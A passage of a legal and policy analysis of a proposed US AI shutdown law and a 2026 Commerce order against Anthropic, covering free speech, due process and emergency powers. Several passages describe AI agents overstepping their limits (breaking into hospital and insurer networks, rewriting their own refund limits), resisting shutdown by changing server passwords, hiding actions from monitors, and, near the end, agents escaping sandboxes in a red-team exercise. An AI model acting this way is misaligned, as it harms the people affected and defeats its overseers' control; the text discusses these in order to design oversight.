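As drafted in July, H.R. 9917 would not change export law, so even if the bill became law, the Commerce Department could send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

The draft does answer some of the questions that Lieu and his colleagues put to Lutnick.

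| What the House members asked about | The June order | The July draft |
|---|---|---|
| The facts behind an order | Lutnick cited legal grounds but gave no facts | The Secretary must determine that a covered incident has occurred |
| Equal treatment | The letter named one developer | The same thresholds apply to all, but the Secretary chooses when to act |
| When access returns | "Until further notice" | No time limit and no duty to lift the order |
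| Who can restore access | Commerce, after several agencies approved the fixes | The Secretary or the D.C. Circuit |

Lieu's draft would improve on the Export Control Reform Act most by letting a company challenge an order in court as disproportionate. The Act exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary rules for judicial review of federal agencies, although judges can still hear claims that an official exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

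But these protections apply only if officials use the new law. Suppose the law is in force and an administration wants to take a developer's model offline because the developer has criticized the president. If there has been no covered incident, officials can still try an export letter. If one of the model's agents has recently rewritten its own refund limit, they can call that loss of control and issue an emergency order. The company might well win in court, but the law would have given the administration a second way to act.

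If an agent has gone out of control and officials are acting in good faith, the draft law would let them order something milder than a worldwide shutdown, on firmer legal ground, so they would have less reason to stretch export law. The draft would therefore help conscientious officials most, and would do much less to restrain officials who would abuse their power.

A statute could also restrain them indirectly. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and several justices gave weight to the fact that Congress had set out other procedures for such disputes and declined to authorize seizures. A developer could similarly argue that Congress had written a procedure for shutting down AI models and that Commerce had evaded it. The argument would be strongest if a covered incident had occurred and Commerce had ignored the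 new law. It would be weaker in a case like Anthropic's, where Commerce could say it was protecting technology from foreign spies, a purpose the AI Kill Switch Act does not address.

Congress could settle the matter with a clause barring officials from using export controls to cut off domestic users of a hosted model, as the 2011 cybersecurity bill ruled out an internet shutdown. The Commerce Department could still stop a company from sending model weights to China.

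Such a clause might leave officials with no quick way to stop a model with a serious jailbreak before an incident occurred, because it would take away the export-law route. Congress would have to accept that gap or write a separate power to cover it, with a standard of evidence that a company could contest.

The June order is therefore a good reason to reject or amend H.R. 9917 as drafted, but not to oppose every statute. Without one, officials could still use export controls as they did against Anthropic, and they may soon have clearer legal authority to do so. The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending in Congress in June, would explicitly let the export office regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that the office lacks that authority now. If Congress passed both this bill and Lieu's without limiting either, a future Commerce Secretary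 could repeat the June order with one of its main legal weaknesses removed.

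## The free speech objection

Shutting down a popular AI model could silence many people, even if the official who ordered it had no wish to punish anyone. People use chatbots to look things up, draft letters and test arguments. An order to stop inference would end all of these uses at once, although nearly all of them are lawful. In its July interview with Adam Thierer about the AI Kill Switch Act, Reason magazine paraphrased him as seeing concerns under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, in "heavy-handed attempts to regulate content". In his own words, he warned only that such a switch would be dangerous if officials abused it.

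Thierer did not spell out a legal argument, but it would go roughly like this. The text a model writes is constitutionally protected speech. The developer has a right to offer it, and users have a right to read it and use it in their own speech. A shutdown order stops this speech before it occurs, which makes the order a prior restraint, and US courts presume those to be unconstitutional.

The free speech objection is to the power to order a shutdown. It largely does not apply to a requirement that companies keep a working off switch, because keeping one does not restrict anyone's speech.

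### What civil-liberties groups have said

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to the June 2026 order against Anthropic on free speech grounds. It argued that "Freedom of expression requires access to these tools" and compared the order to the export controls on encryption software that it fought in the 1990s. Its cases against those controls helped establish that computer code is speech. However, EFF accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might justify limited rules, provided they were rational and evenhanded.

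The encryption cases are an imperfect precedent. They involved programmers who wanted to publish source code that others could read and learn from, whereas users of Fable 5 never see its code or weights. The cases would therefore help a developer that wanted to publish its weights more than one that wanted to keep a hosted service running. Courts have also let the government regulate what code does. In 2001 a federal appeals court agreed that a program for breaking DVD encryption was speech but still upheld an order against a website that had posted it.

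In an executive order on September 18, Governor Newsom asked experts to advise within two months on strengthening California's AI laws, possibly by requiring a kill switch for frontier models. Alajaji, Noble and colleagues (2026), writing for the civil-liberties group EFF in *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI*, welcomed the order as the start of a needed conversation. They said the most immediate concerns were present harms, such as biased automated decisions about employment, rather than "rogue super-intelligence". That position is compatible with either supporting or opposing an off switch.

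The Free Software Foundation campaigns for users' control over their software. Its campaigns manager, Greg Farough, accepted the idea of a switch but objected to centralizing control of it, "especially by the corporations that provide these models", according to FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026). The article's author took him to mean that only the user should be able to activate it. This arrangement would protect users from developers and officials, but it would not stop an agent whose user was happy with what it was doing.

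The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, has written more about the legal status of AI than about shutdowns. A month before the AI Kill Switch Act, one of its leaders warned more generally, in The Eternally Radical Idea's *Nico Perrino on the most important free speech fight*, that governments rarely give up powers over communication and "always abuse them". That is a reason to distrust a power to order shutdowns, but it doesn't give a judge a test to apply.

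### Whether a model's answers are speech

The best-known ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The mother of a 14-year-old boy who killed himself sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk with AI characters. She blamed his death on his conversations with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. It cited earlier lawsuits that had blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on Dungeons & Dragons, Courthouse News reported.

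On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The Free Speech Center reported that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the company had not explained why words that a large language model strings together are speech. The law firm Mintz (2025) noted that she relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barrett had suggested that when a platform leaves moderation to an AI, the results may be too far removed from a human choice to receive full protection.

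Critics quickly attacked the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said that the decision "misses the mark". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warned that if model output had no protection, the government could dictate its content. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had argued the opposite in a brief to the court. It said that the output has no human intent behind it, and that protecting it would keep courts and legislatures from dealing with the harm it does.

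Both warnings are about the consequences of a ruling, and neither shows whether the output is speech. FIRE has a better argument, which concedes that the machine has no rights and relies instead on those of the developer who designed the chatbot and the user who writes the prompt. If a user asks for an essay against tariffs, she has chosen the subject and the side, and a court could protect the essay as her speech without deciding anything about machines. The user's claim is stronger than the developer's, because Barrett's doubt has more force against the developer, which did not choose that essay and probably never saw it.

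*Garcia* does little to settle the matter. It was a trial judge's preliminary ruling, which no other court has to follow, and it concerned damages for a death rather than a government order. *When Chatbots Talk* reports that the case has settled, so an appeals court is unlikely to review it.

Politicians have taken up the issue before the courts have settled it. Minnesota lawmakers have considered denying free speech rights to AI agents, the National Constitution Center reported, although a state law could not take away the constitutional rights of the people who use them. In March 2026 the Trump administration wrote in a framework sent to Congress that the federal government "must defend free speech" in its AI policy. Three months later, an administration order took two of Anthropic's models offline.

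### Whether users have a right to receive the answers

The First Amendment protects readers as well as speakers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive the chatbot's "speech", though she had not decided that the output was speech.

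This right applies only against the government. A user has no First Amendment claim when a developer withdraws a model for its own reasons, even if the user loses months of work, but has an argument if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered the withdrawal.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives draft, however, only the company may challenge an order, and users are entitled only to notice. Anthropic negotiated over the June order instead of suing. A developer in that position may have good commercial reasons to drop an argument that its users would have pressed.

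### Prior restraint or regulation of conduct

Whether a shutdown counts as a prior restraint depends largely on why the government ordered it. Two Supreme Court cases about closing a business show this.

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. The state had acted because of what the paper printed, and the closure stopped the paper from publishing more of the same. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), the Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent New York from closing an adult bookstore where an investigator had seen prostitution. The Court said this was not a prior restraint because the state had not decided in advance that any book was forbidden, and the owners could sell the same books elsewhere.

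An order to shut down a model that has been breaking into hospitals looks more like *Arcara*, since the government would be responding to the break-ins and not to anything the model wrote for its readers. But the comparison is only partial, because a bookseller can reopen down the street, while a model ordered to stop everywhere has nowhere else to run. The developer might be able to offer an older model, as a bookseller might offer different books.

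Conduct that also expresses something falls between these cases. FIRE's *What can burning a draft card teach us about agentic AI?* applies the leading precedent, *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which a protester burned his draft card on courthouse steps. The Court upheld his conviction because the government had punished him for destroying the card and not for his opinion of the Vietnam War. Under the *O'Brien* test, the government must act within its constitutional powers, further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and restrict speech no more than that interest requires.

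FIRE usefully points out that whether the First Amendment protects what a system does depends on the function the government regulates, not on the system's autonomy. If a user tells an agent to persuade her senator to vote against a bill, the task is political speech, even if the agent chooses every argument and writes every message. If she tells it to drive her to Philadelphia, the task is transport, even though the car exchanges messages with maps and sensors.

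The distinction between speech and action seems to help the sponsors. In a press release quoted by Reason, Lieu said we are moving "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions", and the actions worry him. But one model can do both. An order that blocked an agent's access to other computers would regulate only action, while an order to stop inference would also stop the model from writing, for example, an essay about tariffs.

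Courts then choose how closely to examine the government's case. They apply strict scrutiny to laws that target speech because of its content. The government must prove that such a measure is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few measures survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest need only be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the measure must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A law that looks neutral still gets strict scrutiny if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of the speech, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message.

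TechFreedom argued that most AI proposals are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny. Its examples were bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI. The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to challenge on these grounds because its triggers are incidents such as sabotage and large economic damage rather than topics of conversation.

The June order against Anthropic is easier to attack. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), by a law professor, observes that the government was evidently trying to control certain dangerous outputs as exports, such as those that might help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. Restricting information because of what a reader might do with it is much closer to restricting content. Preventing cyberattacks might well be a compelling interest, but Commerce would have had to show that cutting off every foreign user, including those who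 wanted help with homework, was a narrow way to pursue it.

### The comparison with TikTok

The closest Supreme Court case is *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), which concerned a video app with more than 170 million American users. Congress had made it unlawful to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States from January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. The Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. The vote was 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*.

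The law regulated the app's ownership and not its videos, so the justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have decided that it did, writing that precedent "leaves no doubt" that the law implicated the First Amendment, as quoted in Reason's *All The Things TikTok v. Garland Did Not Decide*.

The Court applied intermediate scrutiny. The government said it wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' personal data, which has nothing to do with the content of the videos, and the Court gave the government's national security judgment "substantial respect". The government also argued that China could secretly manipulate what users saw. TikTok replied that this reason concerned content and so required strict scrutiny. The Court did not resolve that dispute because it found that Congress would have passed the law over the data concern alone.

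This could greatly help a government lawyer defending an AI shutdown. If the government may close a platform on which 170 million people speak, it can presumably shut down a model that has been attacking computer networks, since stopping the attacks also has nothing to do with anyone's opinions. But the two measures differ in ways that would matter to a judge.

| | TikTok law | Order under the AI Kill Switch Act |
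|---|---|---|
| Who picks the target | Congress, by name | The Secretary |
| Reason | Chinese access to users' data | A covered incident |
| Warning | About nine months | None required |
| Way to keep operating | Sell the app | None guaranteed |
| Speech at stake | Users' videos and the app's selection of them | The model's answers and users' work with it |

The most important difference is probably who chooses the target. The Court deferred to a law that Congress had passed after years of investigation and failed negotiations. When President Trump tried to restrict TikTok on his own in 2020 under an emergency powers statute, federal courts blocked the restrictions because they exceeded that statute. An order under Lieu's bill would have the statutory authority that those restrictions lacked, but it would rest on one official's reading of an incident that Congress had not examined.

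The Court also allowed Congress to single out TikTok because a foreign adversary could use its control of the app to gather data. An American developer has no foreign adversary controlling it, so the government would have to justify singling it out by how its model behaved. Evidence about the incident would therefore matter much more than it did in TikTok's case.

The justices warned against reading too much into their decision. They had heard the case only a week earlier, and they quoted an old caution that courts facing new technology should not "embarrass the future". TikTok later reached a deal with the Trump administration and kept operating, according to the law firm Benesch, so the ruling never led to a lasting shutdown.

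### The account-suspension clause

The bill's least noticed speech problem is the duty to be able to suspend accounts the Secretary has identified as a risk, even if the risk is only that someone will break the law or the developer's terms of service. The duty also covers any "use pattern" she identifies.

The draft does not define "use pattern". The term could mean something purely technical, such as a thousand linked accounts probing the same bank's servers, or a subject, such as questions about how to hold a protest outside a detention center.

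The reference to terms of service is stranger, because it could lead a government official to apply a speech rule that the government has no power to make. A developer's terms might forbid using its chatbot to write campaign material. The developer may enforce that rule, because the First Amendment does not bind private companies, but Congress could not impose it on the public. The Secretary would be applying that rule by identifying a volunteer who is drafting leaflets against the president's party as likely to break the terms.

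As drafted, the clause does not require the company to suspend the volunteer. The Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident. A fault in a retailer's refund agent could not lawfully justify cutting off someone who writes leaflets. On this reading, the clause is fairly mild, since AI companies can already close accounts.

But a company may not feel free to ignore a list of names from a department that can subpoena its records and, after an incident, shut down its main product. The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices about titles it found objectionable. The commission could not ban the books, but distributors withdrew them, and the Court held the practice unconstitutional. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court unanimously repeated that officials may not coerce private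 companies into suppressing speech for them.

The volunteer would therefore have a good claim if she could prove what had happened. However, the draft requires the company to tell users about an order, but not about an identification made without an order, and it exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court turned away social media users who had not shown a strong enough link between officials' pressure and the platforms' decisions about their posts. She could easily fail for the same reason.

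Even a formal order suspending someone over a "risk" of lawbreaking would raise a free speech problem. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. If a state can't cut convicted offenders off from such services altogether, the Secretary would need a good reason to cut off a person who has not yet done anything wrong.

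Congress could fix most of this by deleting the words "or the Secretary" and the reference to terms of service. Officials who learned that foreign hackers were using certain accounts could still warn the company, and the company would still have to be able to suspend those accounts.

### A cyberattack and an embarrassing answer

Supporters can answer the whole objection by arguing that the bill's triggers depend on a system's behavior, not its viewpoint. We can test this reply with two hypothetical orders.

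In the first case, agents running on a covered model are supposed to tidy a hospital chain's billing records. They break into an insurer's network instead and cause $150 million in damage, which neither the developer nor the hospital intended. The Secretary orders the developer to cut the model's agents off from the internet but lets the chatbot keep running.

The government should win this case easily, because the order barely restricts anyone's speech and the government would have the same interest in stopping the attack if an ordinary computer program had carried it out. If the Secretary had shut down the whole model, she would have had to explain why the narrower order was not enough. She could probably do so if the fault lay in the weights and any user's request might trigger it. If the fault lay only in the software that connected the agents to the internet, shutting down the chatbot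 would look hard to defend, even under intermediate scrutiny.

In the second case, a week before an election, the same chatbot tells users that the president's account of a failed military raid is false. The developer had instructed it to stay neutral on political questions. The Secretary declares a loss of control and orders the developer to block all answers about the administration.

The reply about behavior is weaker than it appears. The draft's examples of loss of control include a system "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer in a context relating to critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context". The draft does not define "high-stakes", which in its ordinary sense would include an election. Most of a chatbot's behavior is producing text, so a trigger based on behavior can cover what the text says.

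But the order would almost certainly fail in court. The Secretary could not justify it without referring to the content of the answers, so strict scrutiny would apply, and sparing the president embarrassment is not a compelling interest. The case would look much like *Near*. But unless judges suspended the order within days, the election would be over before the developer won.

A Secretary who wanted to silence the chatbot would also be unlikely to say so. She could shut the model down and cite a $40 refund error by another agent running on it. Judges could ask, as in the TikTok case, whether the government would have acted for the neutral reason alone, and they would probably not believe that she had closed a national chatbot over $40. If a real cyberattack happened in the same week, she could cite that instead, and the judges would find it much harder to tell why she had acted.

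Developers might also censor their models without being ordered to. After the June action against Anthropic, Thierer and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute wrote that the government should not hang "a Sword of Damocles over every lab's head", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*. They were worried about delayed models, but a developer under the same threat could also train its chatbot to avoid criticizing officials, and a court would have no order to review.

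Congress could reduce the danger by specifying that lawful answers to users are never a covered incident by themselves. The cyberattack would still qualify. The exception would have to exclude a model's statements to its monitors, because a model can conceal its actions through words alone.

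## The due process objection and the safeguards offered in reply

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone, including a company, of property "without due process of law". Officials usually satisfy it by telling the owner what they plan to do and hearing the response before they act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could lose its main product before it had a chance to respond. Its first appeal would go to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who had issued the order and could reject the appeal by not replying for five days.

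Critics have so far made this objection mostly about the June 2026 order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department gave no public reasons. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* compared the order with the voluntary testing framework that President Trump had called for ten days earlier, and described the order as mandatory preclearance "applied with even less process". The think tank CEPA noted that US and UK officials had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, yet the US government disabled it within 24 hours of a company's complaint.

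H.R. 9917 would give developers considerably more process than Anthropic got. Whether that is enough depends partly on how urgent the danger is, because American courts have long let officials act before holding a hearing in an emergency.

### When officials may act before a hearing

Chicago health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold storage warehouse had gone bad, and demanded that the warehouse company hand them over to be destroyed. The company refused, arguing that it was entitled to a hearing first. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the owner had no right to a prior hearing, even if the food would keep for a while.

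The owner could still sue after the food was destroyed, and the inspectors' own verdict on it would not count against the owner, according to LSU Law's *The Classic Case of Destruction of Bad Food without a Hearing*. The inspectors would have to convince a jury that the poultry was unfit to eat.

The case also gives weaker support for a broad shutdown. The inspectors had blocked the warehouse's other business until it handed over the barrels of poultry. The Court remarked that this seemed arbitrary and indefensible, but did not have to rule on it because the company had stopped pressing the point. Shutting down a whole model over one customer's faulty agent would be closer to blocking the warehouse's other business than to destroying the bad poultry.

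Coal mining provides a closer precedent. A 1977 federal law requires inspectors to stop a mining operation at once if it creates an imminent danger to the public or threatens significant, imminent harm to the environment. According to Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*, a trial court found that 30-day stoppages without prior notice or a hearing denied due process. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the same dispute in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) and upheld the stoppages. It held that officials may take away a significant property interest without a prior hearing when they must act swiftly to protect public health and safety.

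But the mining law had limits that Lieu's draft lacks. The danger had to be imminent, and a stoppage expired after 30 days unless the government held a public hearing at or near the mine. The owner could also ask for temporary relief and was entitled to a decision within five days. The draft also has a five-day deadline, but the Secretary can meet it without taking any action.

Courts usually decide how much process is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits without a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed three things:

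- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much another safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of that safeguard

Eldridge lost partly because he could submit written evidence before the decision and would receive back payments if he later won. Lieu's draft does not guarantee a developer either protection.

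A developer ordered to stop its main model could lose most of its revenue, and the order could be a mistake. A Secretary who acted in July on the best public information about the Hugging Face breach might have shut down GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to have played only a smaller part.

The government's interest varies much more. If agents are breaking into hospitals, waiting a day for a hearing could cost lives, and a court would almost certainly let the Secretary act first. There is no such hurry if a retailer's agent has paid an unauthorized refund, but the draft treats both as covered incidents. Judges would therefore probably uphold the power in general and strike down particular orders.

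Due process also limits how long the hearing can be delayed. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a racehorse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on his horse. The Supreme Court accepted the lack of a prior hearing but found a violation because state law did not assure him a prompt hearing afterward. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), it accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a bank president's suspension. A grand jury had already indicted him, so a body other than the regulator had found reason to suspect him.

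Lieu's draft guarantees neither a prompt court ruling nor an independent review of the evidence. This is a stronger constitutional objection than the complaint that the Secretary reviews her own order. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a Wisconsin medical board investigate a doctor and then decide whether to suspend his license, so letting the Secretary reconsider her own order is probably constitutional too. It is a weak check, though, because to reverse the order she would have to admit within days that she had been wrong.

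### Emergency powers over food, aircraft and European AI models

Unilateral agency orders are less unusual than the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested in a Supreme Court brief about environmental enforcement, which called a system of such orders "an aberration among administrative law statutes". Congress has given the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) powers to act quickly, and the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose AI model.

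| Power | Who decides | Proof needed | Time to a hearing | Reviewer | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act order | Secretary of Homeland Security | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | No hearing on the order; a petition gets an answer, or counts as refused, within 5 days | The Secretary; the D.C. Circuit | No limit |
| Mandatory food recall | FDA commissioner | A reasonable probability that adulterated food, or food with an undeclared allergen, will cause serious illness or death | Within 2 days of an order to stop distribution | The FDA; then a federal court | No limit |
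| Emergency suspension of an aviation certificate | FAA administrator | Safety requires it, and an emergency exists | A ruling on the emergency within 5 days of a petition; a final decision within 60 days of an appeal | National Transportation Safety Board; then a court of appeals | Set by the order |
| Emergency grounding of an aircraft type | FAA administrator | The administrator's opinion that a safety emergency exists | No deadline, but a proceeding must begin immediately | A court of appeals | No limit |
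| EU restriction or withdrawal of a model | European Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | At least 10 working days to respond beforehand; if too urgent, as soon as possible afterward | EU courts | No limit |

Lieu's draft leaves out an expiry date, which is not unusual. The FAA's order grounding the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, also had none, and the agency lifted it 20 months later.

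The draft's safeguards before and just after an order are weaker than those for FDA food recalls. The FDA must first give a company the chance to recall a product voluntarily. If the company refuses, the agency can stop distribution immediately, but it must offer a hearing within two days and can order the recall only after that. These steps can take only days, as they did in 2018, when the FDA issued its first mandatory recall order, over kratom products contaminated with salmonella.

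The aviation law on certificates is the most useful comparison because it sets the same deadlines as Lieu's draft. An airline that wants to contest the emergency has 48 hours to petition the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates accidents, and receives an answer within five days. If the Board finds no emergency, the airline can keep flying during its appeal. Lieu's draft may have borrowed this timetable, but it does not provide for review by an outside agency.

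Under another food law, the FDA's failure to act favors the food's owner instead. The FDA can hold suspicious food for up to 30 days. If the owner appeals and the agency does not offer a hearing and reach a decision within five days, the hold ends automatically.

The EU power is the closest in subject but the least like an emergency power. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure, and it can make the developer's promises binding instead of imposing a measure. Independent scientific experts can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the Commission can appoint them to evaluate it. A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

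Under EU rules, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation before it can request measures to reduce a risk, but oddly, the clause on withdrawing a model doesn't repeat that requirement. Supporters of Lieu's bill could fairly reply that their draft requires firmer evidence than the EU does, since an incident must already have happened.

### What the bill's safeguards are worth

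The draft's safeguards would have improved on the June order, and several would help even if the Secretary acted in good faith. Consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence could reveal a fact that Homeland Security had missed, such as evidence that a foreign government was controlling the agents. The report to Congress would describe the Secretary's determination and every action she ordered, so lawmakers could question her about a bad order. Notice would give a hospital some chance to move its work to a backup.

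Reconsideration is useful for plain mistakes. If an order names the wrong version of a model, the company can point this out in an afternoon, and the Secretary can correct the order without waiting for a judge.

Review by the D.C. Circuit is the most valuable protection, because the judges do not answer to the president and can suspend the order while they consider the case. Under Lieu's draft bill, a developer could also comply with the order and still go to court immediately. By contrast, the Environmental Protection Agency maintained for years that landowners could not challenge its compliance orders in court until the agency sued them, while potential fines grew every day. The Supreme Court rejected that position in *Sackett v. EPA* (2012).

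The hearing before penalties protects a company that refuses to comply. In *General Electric v. Jackson* (2010), the D.C. Circuit upheld federal orders to clean up toxic waste, partly because a company could refuse and only a court could then fine it. Under Lieu's draft, the Secretary would impose the fine after a hearing in her own department. With fines of up to $20 million a day, few companies would risk refusing.

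### What the bill leaves out and what each repair would cost

Suppose that at two in the morning on a Saturday, agents running on a hosted model are moving through the networks of several hospitals. A safeguard that officials must complete before they issue a shutdown order gives the agents more time, while one that applies after the order does not slow the response.

The draft would require the Secretary to explain her determination to Congress but not to the company, which could spend its 48 hours guessing what to rebut. Including reasons in the order might delay it by an hour, or not at all if the Secretary could give the order by phone and send the reasons later that day.

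In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado (2026) complained that the government had presented its evidence against Fable 5 only verbally. She proposed written notice, a chance to respond and fix the problem, fixed timelines and an appeal. She modeled this process on how software companies handle newly discovered flaws. The government would disclose the jailbreak confidentially, give the developer a set period to repair it, and escalate only if the repair failed.

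That procedure suits a jailbreak that nobody has yet exploited. It would be far too slow for the hospital attack, because even a one-day repair period would give the agents another day. Maldonado allowed for this with an exception for credible risks of catastrophic harm. Congress could write the same exception into the bill but would have to define it narrowly, since an official in a hurry would be tempted to call every case catastrophic.

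The Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, but the draft sets no standard of proof for that decision. A court would probably apply the ordinary test for federal agencies and judge whether her decision was reasonable on the evidence she had, without deciding for itself whether she was right.

Congress could use two standards of proof. For the first few days, officials would need only reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred, which they could establish in minutes from the hospitals' logs. To keep the order in force after that, they would have to show that an incident more likely than not occurred and that the danger continues. A demanding standard at the start would be a mistake, because OpenAI itself took weeks to give a full account of which model had done what.

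Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting a US model with private weights, that open-weight or foreign systems do not already have the dangerous ability. This is a sensible test for a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5, since restricting one model achieves little if others can do the same thing. But the test could take days, and it should not apply to the hospital case, because another model's ability to attack the hospitals is no reason to let this one continue.

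Nobody outside the Secretary's department would have to confirm the technical findings. Rozenshtein reported that, days before the June order, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a model found "in light of third-party assessment" to pose unacceptable risks. An article in War on the Rocks argued that the Anthropic episode showed the voluntary approach was failing, and called for the kind of review body that Trump's June executive order was written to avoid.

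A full outside assessment before an order would take too long. The report by METR and Redwood Research on the July breach, for example, appeared more than a month after the attack. A standing panel with security clearances could instead start work when the order took effect and give a preliminary opinion within three days, without delaying the shutdown. Its members would need protection from dismissal, or they would be as easy for the president to replace as the Secretary is.

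Maldonado's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks would help the panel without slowing it down. It would work like the public system for cataloging software flaws, and regulators and developers would agree on what "severe" means before an emergency.

Congress could also require the Secretary to get a judge's approval for a shutdown. Federal judges can hear urgent requests at night, but explaining the hospital attack to a judge might take several hours. Surveillance law avoids this kind of delay by letting the attorney general authorize foreign intelligence surveillance without a warrant in an emergency, then requiring the attorney general to apply to a court within seven days. A similar rule for AI would let the shutdown begin at once and end after a week unless a judge approved it.

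A seven-day rule would partly make up for the missing expiry date, since the judge could approve the order for only 30 days at a time. An order might lapse while the model was still dangerous, but officials could avoid this by applying for renewal early. If the fault was in the model's weights, the evidence for renewal should be easy to produce. Reversing the effect of the Secretary's silence carries a similar risk, because her staff might be too busy with the attack to answer a petition in time. Requiring at least a short written answer seems worth that burden.

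Congress could set a deadline for the D.C. Circuit's decision, such as 30 days. The shutdown order would stay in force until then, so the deadline would not make the hospitals less safe. The judges would have less time to understand difficult technical evidence, but a company whose main product is offline would usually prefer a quick decision to a more polished one.

Because only the company may seek review, its customers might have no way to challenge a shutdown order. In *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge federal milk price orders because Congress had given that right to milk handlers. The Constitution might not help customers either. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government had stopped Medicare and Medicaid payments to a nursing home, and the Court held that the residents had no right to a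 hearing because their loss was only indirect. A hospital that loses its AI model is in much the same position, though a user with a free speech claim has a better argument.

Letting every user sue would overwhelm the court. Congress could instead let users ask for an exception, for example to keep a model running on an isolated hospital system. Officials could consider these requests after the shutdown, so they would not slow the initial response. But each exception would leave part of the model running, and someone would have to check that it was safe.

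Lieu's draft provides no compensation for a mistaken shutdown order, and the federal government's legal immunity would probably defeat an ordinary claim for lost business. The warehouse company in 1908, by contrast, could have recovered damages if its poultry had been sound. A company that earns $500 million a year from its models would lose about $41 million during a mistaken 30-day shutdown, not counting later losses from customers who never came back.

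The 2010 cybersecurity bill would have required the Treasury to pay for damage caused by emergency orders. A similar clause in an AI shutdown law would add no procedural step, but it might make the Secretary hesitate in an emergency if the money came from her own department. Paying from general Treasury funds, and only when a court found that she had lacked reasonable grounds, would reduce that hesitation. However, the court condition would leave a developer uncompensated when officials had acted reasonably but were wrong.

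## Whether a shutdown power would be proportionate

The order power in the AI Kill Switch Act is meant to stop a dangerous AI system before it does more damage. Critics call the power disproportionate, arguing that a switch would not work, that companies already stop when they should, and that a shutdown could hurt more people than it protects.

### Whether a switch would stop anything

The rogue AI in the Washington Examiner article has changed the passwords on its servers, so the people trying to stop it cannot get in. DW also reported concerns that models may one day be able to bypass a switch.

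Engineers can stop a hosted model even if it doesn't follow instructions, though. If someone types "stop" into a chat, the model processes the message and might not follow it. An engineer who halts inference gives the command to the computers that run the model. If that fails, data center staff can disconnect those computers or cut their power. The objection becomes serious if agents have broken into the systems the engineers use, or have left programs running on someone else's computers.

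There is evidence that developers can have imperfect control over their own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI had teams of its agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses earlier in the year, one of which could have kept hundreds of agents' actions from being monitored. OpenAI told both groups it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they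 had not verified this.

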